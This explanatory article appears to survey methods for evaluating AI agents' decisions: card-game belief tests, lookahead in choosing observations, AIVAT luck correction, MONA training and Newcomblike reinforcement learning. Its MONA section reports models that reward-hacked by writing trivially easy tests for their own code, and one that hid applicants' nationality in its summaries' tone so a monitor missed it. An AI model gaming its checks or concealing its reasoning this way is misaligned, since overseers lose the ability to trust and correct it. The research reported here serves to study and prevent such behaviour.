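The models' actions fitted their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random actions. In settings where a model's action usually changed with the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo was 4 points below chance. A model's total winnings would not show whether it misjudged the opponent's cards or judged them well but acted badly.

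The log also showed that models sometimes ignored the cards. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the reference policy varied its action, the model never varied its own in response to the situation. This was partly because the models always gave their most likely reply. It became much less common when the researchers allowed a little randomness, so an evaluator should repeat such a test with different randomness settings before attributing the behavior to the model.

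### Choosing where to look

Some decisions are valuable only because of what they make possible later. In *Choosing What to Observe*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read a document through a limited number of close-ups. A routing field identifies which of two tables holds the answer. Each table is equally likely to contain a yes or a no, and the routing field is equally likely to point to either table.

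| First close-up | Best accuracy with one close-up | Best accuracy with two |
|---|---|---|
| Routing field | 50% | 100% |
| Either table | 75% | 75% |

With one close-up, an agent that opens a table finds the answer half the time and has to guess otherwise. With two close-ups, it should read the routing field and then open the right table.

Liu and colleagues ran two programs on the same 30 cases. One, a one-step rule, chose each close-up as if it were the last, so it always opened a table first. The other, a full-lookahead rule, planned for all the remaining close-ups. With two close-ups, the one-step rule got 21 answers right and the full-lookahead rule got all 30.

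Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 got 23 of these cases right, slightly more than the one-step rule, but it made the best first choice in only 9 cases. In 12 cases it finished with yes and no equally likely, and 7 of its 23 correct answers were lucky guesses in those cases.

A good first choice can also come from habit. With two close-ups, an agent that always opens the routing field makes the same first choice as one that plans ahead. To tell them apart, the researchers used pairs of cases that differed only in the number of close-ups. Five open-weight models each faced 40 pairs, and none ever switched correctly from a table to the routing field. GPT-5 mini switched correctly in all 48 pairs of a similar test.

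When a run contains several decisions, the evaluator can add up their shortfalls. Suppose an agent can take two close-ups, and it reads the routing field and then opens the wrong table. Its best achievable accuracy stays at 100% after the first choice but drops to 50% after the second, so the first choice has no shortfall and the second has a shortfall of 50 points. The final guess has none, since both answers are equally likely. Averaged over runs, the total shortfall equals the gap between the agent's accuracy and the best possible accuracy, so the scores for single choices agree with the aggregate score.

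On a harder task with three close-ups, this accounting showed where three of the models lost accuracy. Their choice of the first close-up lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average, while their choices of the second and third together lowered it by 22 to 27 points. Bad final answers lowered it by another 6 to 14. The models were right only 54% to 58% of the time, but choosing a better first close-up would have made almost no difference.

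### What the evaluator has to get right

A decision score is only as good as its reference policy. One of the four opponents in the card games always bet, so its bets in Kuhn poker revealed nothing about its card. A player holding the queen should therefore put the chance that this opponent has the king at 50%. The reference policy implies 75%, so a model with the correct belief gets an error of 0.25. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that their reference is one of many equilibria, so it may penalise actions that are just as valuable. They therefore treat distance from it as a deviation, not a loss.

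The reference also includes assumptions about later decisions. Reading the routing field is the best first choice only if the agent will then open the table the field points to. If the agent will ignore the field, the close-up used to read it is wasted.

The evaluator must also know what the agent saw. In one of the visual tests, a blurred overview was supposed to hide the values in each region, but a simple calculation on the image recovered all 120. An agent that noticed this could have made good choices that looked like mistakes. Liu and colleagues replaced the images and left the flawed version out of their comparisons. At the refund desk, an agent might approve a flagged request because of a customer message that is missing from the log.

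Asking an agent what it believed doesn't fully solve this, because its answer may not be the belief behind its action. In the card games, the request for a belief included an instruction to assume an unexploitable opponent, while the request for an action didn't describe the opponent. Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from that difference.

Outside simple games, evaluators usually have to estimate the value of each action. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, an action that looks more than 2ε worse than another really is worse. A shop whose cost estimates may be off by $5 should therefore mark a choice as a mistake only if it looks more than $10 worse than the best one. Approving a flagged request looks $44 worse than refusing it, so the shop should mark approval as a mistake.

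### Subtracting luck from a total

An evaluator who has no trusted reference policy can still average the payoffs of whole runs, but luck makes the average noisy. After 20 runs of the opening gamble, the standard error is about $4, as large as the gamble's value. If the evaluator knows the odds of a chance event, some of the noise can be removed:

corrected payoff = payoff − (estimated value of what happened − average estimated value beforehand)

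The estimates don't have to be accurate. Suppose an evaluator guesses that a win is worth $5 and a loss −$30. Since wins happen 90% of the time, the average guess is $1.50.

| | Win (90%) | Loss (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | $10 | −$50 | $4 |
| Guessed value | $5 | −$30 | $1.50 |
| Luck (guessed value minus $1.50) | $3.50 | −$31.50 | $0 |
| Corrected payoff | $6.50 | −$18.50 | $4 |

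The average payoff is still $4, because the luck term averages zero whatever the guesses are. But the two results are now $25 apart instead of $60, so the evaluator needs about a sixth as many runs for the same precision. With perfect guesses, every run would score exactly $4.

Poker researchers use a more elaborate version because luck can hide even large differences in skill. The program Claudico lost an 80,000-hand match against professionals by what experts consider a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) corrects for the cards and for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. It also averages over the hidden cards that such a player could have held. In no-limit Texas hold'em, this reduced the standard deviation by about 68%, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. The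 paper also proves that the corrections average zero, so players can't raise their expected score by playing to suit the method.

The correction can change the apparent result of a match. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that the program Pluribus lost chips overall in its best-known test against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it was playing better than they were.

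Needing fewer hands matters even more for language models, which are expensive to test. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents against a strong poker program, uses AIVAT and also reports a tenfold reduction in the hands needed. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a reduction of about thirtyfold for the same system, so 5,000 hands with AIVAT give as precise a result as 150,000 without it. Playing 150,000 hands with a leading model would cost between $10,500 and $45,000.

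The evaluator has to choose the guessed values before seeing the results. To show why, Kim and Sandholm fitted them to the Pluribus hands afterwards. When they chose values that minimised the noise, every player seemed to win more than two big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet). This is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other values, they could make the same player look like a significant winner or a significant loser.

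The evaluator must also know the odds at the moment of the event. An evaluator who draws test requests at random from a fixed list knows the chance of each one and can correct for an unusually hard draw. The same correction doesn't work for a customer's mood at the end of a conversation, because the agent affects it.

### Training on outcomes or forecasts

What an agent learns about the opening gamble depends on how it is scored. If it is penalized for every run that loses money, it will learn to play safe and give up $4 a run. If its reward is the money it receives, it will learn to gamble, but only after enough runs to average out the noise. If its reward is the gamble's expected value, it will learn the same thing sooner. But if the overseer wrongly thinks that the gamble loses 20% of the time, the agent will learn to play safe, and the results of its runs won't correct the error.

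In longer tasks, outcome rewards can also teach an agent to take early steps that set up a high score it doesn't deserve. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method to prevent this. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase the reward for that step plus all later rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

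In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got lower rewards and wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and expressed doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions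 of nationality almost never caught it. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

The forecast must not depend on what happens next. When the researchers replaced the forecast with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the summaries again contained hints about nationality.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a brilliant move that its overseer can't recognise as good, such as move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. In 2025 they thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

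### The agent's decision theory and the overseer's

The overseer chooses between evidential and causal expected value, but the agent also, in effect, uses a decision theory when it chooses the action that will bring the highest reward. Oesterheld analyses mathematically when evidential decision theory describes the agent's behaviour and when causal decision theory does. Newcomb's problem illustrates why this can depend on what the overseer looks at.

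Suppose first that the overseer sees only which action the agent took. The agent's action then causes its reward, so causal and evidential agents both choose the action that the overseer rewards more. An evidential overseer gives the higher reward for taking one box, and a causal overseer gives it for taking both.

Suppose the overseer looks inside the boxes and sets the reward equal to the money the agent receives. The overseer then knows what the boxes contain, so evidential and causal overseers give identical rewards. But the agent must still choose without knowing what is in the opaque box, so its choice depends on its own decision theory. A causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one. As with MONA, an overseer who rewards a forecast instead of the outcome has more control over what the agent does.

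### When rewards depend on the policy

Many learning programs estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when those rewards depend on the learner's own policy, for example because someone predicts it. It proves that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best given how everyone else responds to that policy.

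The best policy may not be ratifiable. At the refund desk where customers threatened to complain, refusing every threat cost less overall, but once a threat had arrived, giving in cost less. A learner rewarded separately for each response to a threat can't settle on refusing, because giving in always looks better.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that a learner sometimes can't reach it. Suppose the predictor in the earlier two-door game knows the learner's current policy and hides the $100 behind the door the learner is less likely to open. If the learner opened each door half the time, neither door would be better, so that policy is ratifiable. But a learner that nearly always opens the door with the higher estimate will find it empty, switch to the other, and then find that one empty too.

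These results are theorems about simple learners, and later tests have also used simple problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds an agent for small Newcomb-like problems. The agent plans for the worst case among several possible models of its environment. The paper cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly instead of only learning the value of each action.

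At the refund desk, a developer could do this by rewarding the agent for the whole month's costs after customers have adapted to its policy. That would favour refusing, but it would give only one reward a month. Alternatively, an overseer could forecast how each refusal will affect future threats and include that in the reward for refusing. The agent would learn much faster, but it could learn the wrong policy if the forecast were wrong.
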